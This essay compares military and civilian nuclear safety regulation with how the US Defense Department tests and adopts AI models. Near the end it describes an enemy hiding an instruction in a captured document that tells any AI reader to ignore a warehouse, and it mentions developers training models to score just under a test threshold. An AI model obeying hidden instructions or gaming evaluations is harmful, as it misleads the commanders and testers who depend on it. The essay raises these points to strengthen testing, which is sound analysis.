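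In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that extended the use of the 1954 licensing exemption for government contractors to privately developed reactors. One directed the Energy Department to approve test reactors outside its laboratories and get at least three running in little more than a year. Another directed the Army to have a reactor operating at a domestic military base by September 2028. It also directed the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors at its sites to power AI data centres, and to begin designating some of those centres as defence facilities.

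A third order, which also started the NRC's rewrite of its rules, requires the NRC to create a faster approval route for designs that the energy or defence department has already tested. A company selling electricity commercially will normally still need an NRC licence, but it could apply with a reactor that has already run.

There is a fair case for this. A developer with a new design needs operating data to convince the NRC, and can't get the data without a reactor. The Energy Department has approved its own experimental reactors for decades and employs people who understand them. The NRC can be very slow. It took about six years to approve NuScale's small reactor design, which was closer to ordinary power reactors than many of the new ones are. The Army also needs power at bases that might lose their grid connection.

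The main objection is that the agency approving the reactors wants them to succeed. The AEC was in the same position over the Lake Erie breeder reactor in 1956, but civilian licensing came with a right to a hearing, which the new route lacks. The safety board would probably not oversee these reactors, because it covers only facilities that operate for national security purposes, and a test of a commercial design may not qualify.

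Small reactors can be dangerous under military ownership too. In January 1961, an Army reactor in Idaho called SL-1 exploded when an operator pulled a control rod out too far by hand, killing three men. The reactor was a government project without a civilian licence, and its design allowed a single rod to set off the accident. Civilian rules were weak in 1961 too, so a licence review might not have caught this flaw.

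The exemption seems defensible for a few small experiments far from towns, but less so as a way into the commercial market. A test reactor that runs for several months without trouble provides good evidence about its fuel and controls but almost none about rare accidents, and the NRC will be under orders to give that evidence weight.

### India's Bhabha research centre

India went further in 2000 and removed an existing regulator from its main weapons laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai. The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board had overseen the centre's safety since the 1980s. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, the government gave that job to an internal committee at the centre. The main reason was secrecy about weapons, but the change also covered the centre's civilian facilities.

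India's regulator was never fully independent, so India lost less by removing the centre from its oversight than the United States would have lost by removing power stations from the NRC's. The regulator reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the department that built and operated the plants. It was still willing to criticise, and in 1995, under Adinarayana Gopalakrishnan, it listed about 130 safety problems at the country's nuclear sites. Gopalakrishnan later objected publicly to the centre's removal.

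In January 2003 a faulty valve at the centre's reprocessing plant in Kalpakkam let highly radioactive waste into a tank meant for less radioactive waste. Six workers received large doses, and the public learned of the accident only months later. After 2000 the centre investigated itself. If the regulator had still overseen the plant, it might also have missed the faulty valve, but it would have had the right to investigate the accident.

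## What safety knowledge passed between military and civilian nuclear work

The US Navy's reactor programme and the weapons plants regulated their own safety in the same decades and under the same parent agencies, but the Navy programme did far better. It also gave the civilian industry its main reactor design and many of its trained people. Designs and people moved between military and civilian work fairly easily, but lessons from accidents often did not, even when nobody was deliberately hiding them.

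### From submarines to power stations

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, began the programme in 1948. He arranged to work for the Navy and the AEC at once, and hired companies to develop two kinds of submarine reactor. One was a pressurised-water reactor, in which pumps circulate water at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling, and the hot water makes steam in a separate loop. The other was cooled by liquid metal. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the Navy tried both at sea in the 1950s, preferred the pressurised-water reactor and used it in all its later nuclear ships.

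After the Eisenhower administration cancelled the AEC's planned aircraft-carrier reactor in 1953, Rickover's group adapted the design for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. It opened in December 1957 as the first full-scale American nuclear plant for purely civilian use. The group published the engineering in detail so that other companies could learn from it. Westinghouse, which had developed the submarine reactor, later sold pressurised-water reactors to utilities, and about two-thirds of American power reactors are now of this type.

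The water reactor suited submarines because it was compact, which matters much less in a power station. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had recommended water reactors for submarines, later worried about making them so much larger for power stations. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and a power station's core produces far more of it than a submarine's.

The Navy also trained many of the people who ran the new plants. All four operators on duty at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, when its accident began in March 1979 had come from the nuclear navy. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the instruments showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the pressure steady. Navy and commercial training both taught operators never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.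 The rule made more sense on a submarine, where a small core is less likely to overheat after a shutdown, and nobody had checked carefully enough whether it suited a larger commercial reactor.

The industry responded by borrowing more from the Navy. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and share reports of what had gone wrong, and chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the submarine *Nautilus*, to run it.

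### The Navy's safety record

At the end of 2024 the U.S. Navy was operating 97 reactors, about as many as all American power companies combined. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reports more than 7,600 combined years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. The Navy's ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

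The figures for pollution are just as good. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, report that since 1971 the whole fleet and its bases have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of any shore. The top inch of soil on a half-acre plot naturally contains more radioactivity than that. In 2025 the Navy took 1,306 mud samples from American harbours and detected no cobalt-60, the main radioactive metal in a naval reactor's cooling water.

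The programme has also been stricter than the law required. It limited each person's radiation dose to 5 rem a year before the federal government adopted the same limit in 1994, and it says nobody has exceeded that dose since 1968.

Nearly all these numbers come from the programme itself. The Environmental Protection Agency's harbour surveys agreed with the Navy's, but Mueller and colleagues cite none after 2005. State officials have also taken their own samples, with similar results. These checks are useful corroboration because anyone with a boat and a good detector can test harbour mud without a security clearance.

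The programme's claim of "no reactor accident" excludes the 1963 sinking of the submarine *Thresher*, with 129 people aboard, because the reactor itself did not fail dangerously. Navy investigators thought that a burst pipe had probably led to an electrical failure and a reactor shutdown, which left the submarine without the power to climb. The programme afterwards changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

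The naval reactor programme's record is worse on land. GAO estimates that the programme must spend $6.5 billion to clean up contamination from its operations at Energy Department sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). That is less than 2% of the lowest official estimate for cleaning up Hanford, but the comparison understates the waste from the Navy's fuel, because another part of the weapons complex spent decades dissolving that fuel in Idaho to recover the uranium, which produced more liquid waste.

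### Why the Navy stayed strict

Military discipline cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet navy also had plenty of it and still had fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 a coolant leak on the submarine K-19 gave eight men fatal radiation doses, and in 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten. The crews' personal interest in safety cannot be the whole explanation either, because Soviet crews lived next to their reactors just as American crews did.

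The American programme kept the same leaders for unusually long periods, so they were likely to see the results of their own decisions. Rickover headed it for more than 33 years, partly because Congress intervened in 1953 when the Navy was about to force him into retirement. His successors normally serve eight years. Frank Bowman and then Kirkland Donald did so between 1996 and 2012, but Donald's successor, John Richardson, left after three.

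Staff at the programme's headquarters also understand its machines, whereas at the weapons plants the contractors knew more than their supervisors. Headquarters engineers write the specifications and make all the major technical decisions, and headquarters stations its own representatives at shipyards, laboratories and contractors' sites.

Because headquarters controls training, it has power over people as well as equipment. A new operator spends 24 weeks studying theory and another 24 mostly learning to run a working reactor, then must qualify again aboard ship. Headquarters examines every officer who wants to become an engineering officer and runs a course that all captains of nuclear ships must complete. A fleet commander who is short of people can't simply promote someone who has failed.

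This arrangement partly separates production from safety, even inside one navy. Fleet commanders want ships at sea, but a different organisation decides whether the reactor and its crew are fit to go. The separation is incomplete because that organisation also designs and buys the reactors. Each shipyard therefore has an audit group outside its radiation control staff, and headquarters representatives carry out their own audits. The programme also sends new reactor designs to the NRC and its expert safety committee, which can criticise a design but cannot refuse it a licence.

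Foreign governments provide a check on the nuclear navy that weapons plants, such as the plutonium plant in Washington state, never had. American nuclear-powered ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and any of those governments could turn them away after an accident. The naval programme says it recognised from the beginning that its ships would need to be accepted in foreign ports.

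The programme has still had ordinary failings. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records to hide it. The Navy caught them itself and removed the captain, as it is supposed to, but only after they had skipped the checks for weeks.

The naval record shows that self-regulation can work, but it gives much less support to an agency that wants to regulate itself without similar staff, leaders or control over training. The AEC was responsible for both the Navy's reactors and the plutonium plants for decades, yet it never built an equivalent organisation for the plants. James Watkins, a retired admiral who had worked for Rickover, tried to bring naval standards to the weapons complex when he became energy secretary in 1989, but its main reactors had already stopped operating by then.

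### The shared safety committee and Three Mile Island

Civilian knowledge reached the weapons plants mainly through the AEC's reactor safety committee, called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards from 1953. Its members were part-time experts from universities, laboratories and industry. In 1957 Congress made it permanent and required it to review commercial applications. Sharing the committee between civilian and weapons reactors was simple and inexpensive, since an engineer who had reviewed a utility's emergency cooling system could then ask about Hanford's.

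After the committee moved to the NRC in the break-up of 1974, the weapons side could still ask for its advice but seldom did.

The timing was unlucky because civilian safety was about to change quickly. In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a worker using a candle to find air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those for safety equipment, and the NRC wrote new fire rules. Later that year the NRC published the first large study of the odds of a reactor accident, which pointed to small leaks and human error as bigger risks than engineers had assumed.

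After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required every commercial plant to improve its control room, its operators' training and its emergency plans. The Energy Department appointed a committee under John Crawford, another veteran of the naval programme, to examine the department's own reactors in light of the accident. In 1981 the committee reported weaknesses in how the department supervised them, and the National Academy of Sciences still found supervision weak in 1987.

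Events at Savannah River in 1988 suggested that the site had not learned Three Mile Island's lesson about operators either. During a restart in August, a reactor there did not respond as its operators had predicted, and they kept withdrawing control rods without first finding out why. That autumn a congressional hearing made public a list of 30 serious incidents at the site's reactors, some of them three decades old. DuPont, the contractor, had compiled the list in 1985. Operator training at the site was still inadequate in 1990, eleven years after Three Mile Island.

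The department had plenty of information about Three Mile Island, since the main investigations were public, but it had no outside group to check whether each new finding applied to its own reactors. It set up such a group, under the former NRC chairman John Ahearne, about thirteen years after the old committee moved. The loss of the committee was only one cause of the delay, and perhaps a minor one compared with the pressure to produce. Had it stayed, the committee might have raised the right questions and had no effect, because its advice had never been binding.

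### Two accidents in 1957

Two military plants had serious accidents within a fortnight in the autumn of 1957, and their governments treated the news very differently.

The first was at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The cooling system failed on a tank of highly radioactive waste, which dried out, heated up and exploded on September 29. The fallout drifted over thousands of square miles. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area, most of them without a truthful explanation.

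The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. The CIA had heard about it by about 1960 but kept its reports classified until 1977. When Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority called the story rubbish. American researchers worked out the probable cause from Soviet papers on contaminated lakes and wildlife, and published their analysis in 1980.

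Hanford could have used the information sooner. In the 1950s its operators added ferrocyanide to some waste tanks to make more room, and ferrocyanide can explode with the nitrates in the waste if the mixture gets hot and dry enough. Reviewers were still worried about this in 1990. Secrecy about Mayak kept a full-scale example of the danger from Hanford's engineers for two decades, though the chemicals at Mayak were somewhat different and Hanford's tanks never exploded.

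The second accident was at Windscale, in north-west England, where an air-cooled reactor made plutonium for British bombs. Radiation gradually stores energy in a reactor's graphite, and the operators heated the core from time to time to release it. On October 10, after one of these heatings, they found the core on fire. They put the fire out with water the next day, and officials banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland because the milk contained radioactive iodine.

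The government could hardly keep the milk ban secret. An inquiry led by the physicist William Penney produced its report within weeks, but the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared that publishing it in full would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. He released a shorter account in November and withheld the report itself, which became public only in 1988.

Even this partial disclosure improved safety, though it did more for civilian plants than for the military one that had burned. British scientists presented their measurements of the fallout at an international conference in 1958, which gave other countries data on how iodine reaches people through milk. The government commissioned further inquiries, and in 1959 Parliament created a licensing system with its own inspectors for commercial reactors. But the law exempted the atomic energy authority's sites, including Windscale,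 which did not need a licence until a state-owned company took it over in 1971.

The government's omissions also mattered. Penney had found that the operators lacked detailed written instructions for heating the core and had too few instruments in the right places, but many people remembered the accident as a mistake by the staff. In the early 1980s, the first official estimate of the resulting cancers left out polonium-210, which the reactor had been making for bombs. Officials raised their estimate of deaths after an outside researcher pointed out the omission.

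British farmers and journalists could complain in ways that people near Mayak could not, so democracy probably explains some of what looks like the effect of publication.

### Leningrad and Chernobyl

The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, had two dangerous features. First, extra steam in the core could increase its power, which made more steam. Second, the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a rod began its 18-second insertion from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which could raise the power there for a few seconds.

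Both problems were worst when the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. On April 26, 1986, they were running a test with the reactor in roughly that state when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concluded that the rods had probably contributed decisively to the accident.

In November 1975, an accident at the first reactor of this type, at Leningrad, damaged part of the core and released radioactivity. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call it a precursor to Chernobyl. A Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg found that the accident had been officially blamed on a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, in a 1991 report that the IAEA printed with its own. Specialists at the ministry that had designed the reactor and ran the nuclear weapons programme understood that the design was at fault. In 1976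 the country's leading nuclear institute argued for an additional, faster shutdown system. Nobody had installed one by 1986, and according to the commission, nobody told the managers of the other plants the real causes of the accident.

The plants did receive a new rule requiring operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the Chernobyl test, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the plant's staff thought its purpose was to spread power evenly through the core. He went to prison for his part in the accident and had reason to defend himself, but the IAEA also concluded that the operators did not know the limit affected the emergency shutdown. The operators broke the rule for hours before the explosion. People are more likely to break a rule they think protects efficiency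 than one they know prevents an explosion.

It is less clear that military secrecy was to blame. The IAEA attributes the operators' ignorance of Leningrad to poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants, and does not say that anyone classified the findings. Secrecy plausibly played a part given the weapons ministry's role, particularly as the state's nuclear safety supervisor was a division of that ministry until 1984. But some warnings got through. Start-up tests in 1983, at a plant in Lithuania and on the reactor that later exploded, revealed the fault in the control rods. In early 1984 the chief designer wrote to all the plants about it and proposed a limit on withdrawing rods. The limit never came into force, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

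American power companies made a similar mistake without any secrecy. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency water. The same kind of valve failed at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, and operators there did the same thing. An engineer at the company that had made both reactors had urged it to warn other customers after Davis-Besse, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. Soviet officials could read about Three Mile Island, but the IAEA found that they had not acted on its lessons either. Openness lets people learn from an accident, but someone must also have the duty and the power to make changes.

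One bad lesson did pass from the Soviet military to the civilian side. After Chernobyl, specialists from the institute responsible for the RBMK's science admitted that years without accidents at military reactors had taught them to rely on correct written instructions. If they were counting naval reactors, there had been accidents, but secrecy about ones like that on the submarine K-19 would have made it easier to believe otherwise.

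As with Windscale, the first public account of Chernobyl blamed the operators. In 1986 Soviet experts told the IAEA that the operators' rule violations had caused the accident, and the agency's advisers found this plausible. The advisers corrected themselves six years later, after learning that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. The Shteynberg commission may have been biased in the operators' favor, since Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl himself. But the designers announced their main technical fixes within about six weeks of the accident, which suggests they had known for some time what was wrong.

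### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

Armed forces buy their most capable AI models from private companies, so civilian developers have much less to learn from military engineering than the power companies had to learn from Rickover. They could still learn from how their models fail in military use.

Buying from developers also makes the Navy's success harder to repeat. Rickover's engineers wrote the specifications for their reactors and knew them as well as the contractors did. A defence ministry that buys a frontier model has to rely on the developer to explain it, much as the Energy Department relied on DuPont at its weapons plants.

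One advantage of private development is that a company can itself carry a lesson between military and civilian work. Westinghouse worked on both submarines and power stations, and an AI developer with security-cleared staff could find a fault on a classified network and fix it in the public model too. But its competitors would learn nothing, and if it could not explain the fix, its civilian customers would be somewhat like the operators at Chernobyl, who had a rule but not the reason for it.

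AI also changes much faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades, so what engineers learned at Leningrad in 1975 was still useful in 1986. A developer may replace a model within months, so a warning that takes two years to declassify could concern a model that nobody uses any more. Repairs are also faster. Soviet engineers had to fit redesigned control rods at one plant after another, whereas a developer can update a model for most of its customers in a day, though isolated military networks may have to wait longer. These differences make the nuclear record a weaker guide to AI. Old warnings may be worth less, but delaying a warning does more harm while the model is still in use.

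Safety findings should carry over more readily between military and civilian AI than between nuclear plants. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a fault in the model itself is present in every copy. Hanford and a commercial power station had physics in common but few parts, and managers at other Soviet plants could believe that Leningrad had just received a faulty part. If officers discover that a base model invents figures when it summarises long documents, doctors using the same model probably have the same problem. Civilian users would learn much less from faults caused by the military's own changes or by conditions found only in war.

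Outsiders can also detect radioactivity without anyone's cooperation. Workers at a Swedish power station picked up Chernobyl's fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced anything. A bad recommendation from an AI system on a classified network leaves nothing for outsiders to detect, so if a defence agency claimed a record as clean as the Navy's, they could not check it the way they can test harbour mud for radioactivity.

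## How defence agencies test AI on their own

The US Defense Department chooses, tests and approves the AI models that run on its classified networks. It also writes most of the rules for doing this and can waive those it wrote. No civilian body has to agree at any stage, although CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, may have examined the same base model before its release.

### From public release to a classified network

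The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to commanders and agency directors on January 9 sets a target of using new frontier models within 30 days of release. If one of the eight companies that supply AI to classified networks released a model on June 1, the department would aim to have it in use by July 1. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the strategy requires the department to meet this deadline but leaves the method to later guidance.

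Officials have already chosen the supplier, so they mainly have to decide whether to accept the new version. Before that version can run on a classified network, an official has to grant an "authority to operate", which means accepting the cybersecurity risk on the department's behalf. This check covers matters such as who can get into the system and whether secrets can leak out, so a model that misreads maps could still pass.

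Whether anyone has to test an AI model's answers depends on how the model is used. If officers use it only to summarise intelligence reports, the civilian guidance in M-25-21 does not apply because it excludes national security systems, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply because the model is not a weapon. That leaves the Pentagon's internal guidance and NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which requires testing but sets no pass mark.

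The department can also skip some tests. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Non-statutory requirements come from the department's own policies rather than an act of Congress, so the board could shorten a test required by a Pentagon manual but not one required by Congress.

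Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, reports that the team removing these barriers works in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary also oversees standards for the early testing of autonomous weapons and helps decide which ones the department may develop. This is a conflict of interest similar to the one the Atomic Energy Commission had over its plutonium plants.

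Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they criticise the department for not building up its ability to test the AI it now adopts faster. It missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August it had not explained their status. In May it went from one frontier AI supplier on its most classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or lawyers. If each of the eight released three important models a year, testers would get a new one about every two weeks, not counting versions the military had modified.

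### The rules for autonomous weapons

Weapons undergo more checks than chatbots. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer chose.

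US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and confirm that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly. When engineers later change the software, testers must check that its critical safety features still work.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. So if a contractor replaced the AI model in an approved attack drone, someone would have to decide whether the new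 model was different enough to need another review, which could be hard to do within 30 days of the model's release.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who decides when and where to launch an autonomous drone might meet that standard without seeing what it hits.

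It is also hard to tell how often the senior review happens. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". That waiver does not cover the testing rules, but the Barrier Removal Board seems able to waive those, since they are mostly department policy.

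A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapon systems, so it arguably excludes software that recommends targets but does not fire at them. Such software can still strongly influence who gets killed. Maven, the command system that American forces used with Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 Iran campaign, can rank targets for an officer, who then decides what to strike.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the broader change of treating the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. The House approach is probably easier to apply, because officials would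 not have to decide which piece of software is the weapon.

### The operational test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 because the people buying a weapon have reasons to judge it favourably. The president appoints the director, who reports to the defence secretary and also sends Congress a yearly report. The law bars major weapons programmes from moving to full production until they complete operational testing, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement.

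In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said some of its work was redundant and not required by law. His argument has some merit, because the armed services run most tests themselves and the office mainly approves their plans and checks their conclusions. But those checks take time and expertise, and a smaller office can examine fewer conclusions closely.

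Directive 3000.09 also requires the office to oversee test standards for autonomous weapons, decide what data the services collect after fielding, and evaluate whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards. It must help arrange monitoring to detect when a changed design or a new battlefield calls for more testing. With AI weapons, those changes may come every few months.

The office might never examine a commercial model that staff use through a chat window, because it would not usually count as a major weapons programme. The cuts therefore matter most for weapons that contain AI.

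The test office has some of the separation that helped the US Navy's reactor programme, but it lacks that programme's long-serving leaders and control over training. The defense secretary, whose programmes the office judges, can also halve its staff.

### What NSPM-11 assigns

NSPM-11 lists "assurance" as one of four pillars of national security AI policy. There it means ensuring that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the White House defined each of those terms. Suppose the army adopts Ferry, the hypothetical route planner. Ferry is reliable if it finds good routes under the conditions its makers planned for, and robust if it still does so when an enemy jams satellite positioning. It is steerable if the army can make it prefer safe roads to fast ones. It is controllable if an officer can notice that it is sending trucks the wrong way and correct it.

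Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls this standard precise in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, co-written with Horowitz. The definitions are clear, but a tester would also need thresholds. The memorandum does not specify how many convoys Ferry may misdirect before it counts as unreliable, or how much jamming it must withstand.

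The memorandum NSPM-11 assigned named officials several tasks related to assurance, most with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Kane and Chaudhry are partly right to object that it named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it.

| Task | Officials responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary | September 3 |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3 |
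| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget director | September 3 |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of national intelligence, defense secretary and NSA director | October 3 |
| Standard test methods | Defense secretary, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | October 3 |

The memorandum names people to write the test methods, but no one to apply them to a particular system before use and no one with the power to reject a system that fails. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for legal use and civil liberties, but a commander who wants a tool for next week's operation is poorly placed to judge it independently. The test range depends on funding from Congress.

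The risk strategy is also narrower than its title suggests. Its stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, which are the usual aims of computer security. It would help stop a spy from tampering with Ferry, but it might do little if Ferry gets lost without any tampering.

NSPM-11 tells agencies to make frontier models available "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. The difference matters because the January target applies to the Pentagon, and the defense secretary could relax it without asking the president.

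Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for autonomous weapons reviews, thinks NSPM-11 mostly continues the Biden memorandum it replaced. He considers the rules reasonable but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry them out. That makes outside checks on the administration's performance more important, and NSPM-11 provides few.

### The deadlines of September and October

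It is unclear whether officials met any of the deadlines in the table. By early December, three months after the Pentagon was due to update Directive 3000.09, there seem to have been no reliable reports that it had done so. The department published the 2023 version, so its silence is some evidence that the update is late, though it may have decided to keep the update private.

The lack of public news is weaker evidence that the other tasks are late, because officials could have finished them on time without the public knowing. The test methods go to White House officials for review before any publication, and parts of them will probably be classified.

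A late directive might be better than a rushed one. In a letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risk that autonomous weapons would kill American troops. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems, because an accident could lead another country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. Horowitz thinks an update makes sense because the technology is changing fast, but says its value depends on its contents.

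NSPM-11 also requires a review of the directive every year, its first fixed review cycle, according to CSIS. This should help the rules keep up with AI, but it also gives each defense secretary a regular chance to loosen them.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the start date for its initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the main milestones, which cover matters such as robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

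### The NSA's role in testing commercial models

Three days before NSPM-11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which concerns the ability of commercial models to carry out cyberattacks. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring that ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting several other officials.

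The civilian standards institute, NIST, has only a consulting role. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, while they design the process. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already tests models for cyber risks.

Developers give the government access to their models voluntarily under the order, though some reports have wrongly described access as mandatory. A developer that declines does not violate the order, which also gives no authority for compulsory licensing. The order's 30-day limit on government examinations is unrelated to the Pentagon's target of adopting models within 30 days of release.

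Developers may still feel pressure to take part, because the government buys their AI and has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff know which attacks would succeed against well-defended networks, and much of that knowledge is classified. Publishing a set of hacking tasks could teach attackers something and let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. The order also allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so some of the findings may reach people who can fix the problems identified.

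The order brings defence expertise into the testing of civilian models but gives civilian testers no new access to military ones. It also makes civilian evaluation more secret by moving the judgement of whether a commercial model is dangerous into a classified process. A hospital that depends on a model cannot learn why the NSA did or did not consider it dangerous.

Publishing the parts that need no secrecy would be a partial remedy. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. A water company could then see how to qualify, while the hacking tasks stayed classified.

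According to Nguyen, the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while the Trump administration has moved testing inside the national security agencies. This is accurate for the systems those agencies buy but less accurate for models awaiting public release, because CAISI still has voluntary testing agreements with the leading developers.

CAISI's other work continues, including its tests of Chinese models and the TRAINS group it runs with defence specialists. In July, NIST announced a new evaluation platform that will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data can make a test harder to cheat, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen.

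CAISI has kept most of its testing work but no longer publishes the results. The NSA now decides what level of cyber ability counts as dangerous.

### What mission tests and model evaluations miss

A mission test checks whether a system does a particular job in realistic conditions. A civilian model evaluation tests the model itself for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, whatever its eventual use. Each can miss faults the other would find.

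Suppose an army uses a commercial model to read captured documents and suggest where the enemy stores ammunition. CAISI might test the base model for months without learning that it confuses two similar place names in the local language. Its tests also would not show that tired officers may accept a confident answer without checking it. Kane and Chaudhry warn about this deference because the models write fluently and can give precise coordinates even when they are wrong.

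The army's own testers would probably find the confusion over place names. But an enemy could also hide a sentence in a document telling any AI that reads it to ignore a certain warehouse. Civilian evaluators routinely check whether models obey hidden instructions like this. Military testers might miss the problem if all their practice documents were genuine. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to consider enemy interference and unexpected behaviour, but it covers weapons, and a document reader is probably not one.

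Mission testers tend to examine one use at a time. If the same model plans truck routes, drafts orders and summarises intelligence, each test team might dismiss a few odd answers as minor. A civilian evaluator running thousands of varied questions would be more likely to find their common cause.

The results of both kinds of test go out of date when the developer changes the model. Testing once before fielding made more sense for most of the military's older AI, which does one task and stays the same. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models need continual testing, partly because their reliability varies so much by task. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models probably do better, but with such a wide range, a good result on one task is still weak evidence of reliability on another.

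Using both civilian and military tests would be better than choosing between them. Civilian evaluators could examine the base model first and tell military testers about its known weaknesses. If the model tended to follow instructions hidden in documents, for example, military testers would know to put some in their practice documents. The military could then report any faults in the base model without revealing details of the mission. TRAINS provides a place for some of this exchange, but neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 requires military testers to use civilian findings.

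### Speed and accepted risk

Critics argue that officials accept more risk from AI when they adopt it for defence. A civilian regulator can ask whether a product is safe enough to sell, but a commander compares an imperfect tool with the danger of fighting without it, and in war that danger can justify a great deal of risk.

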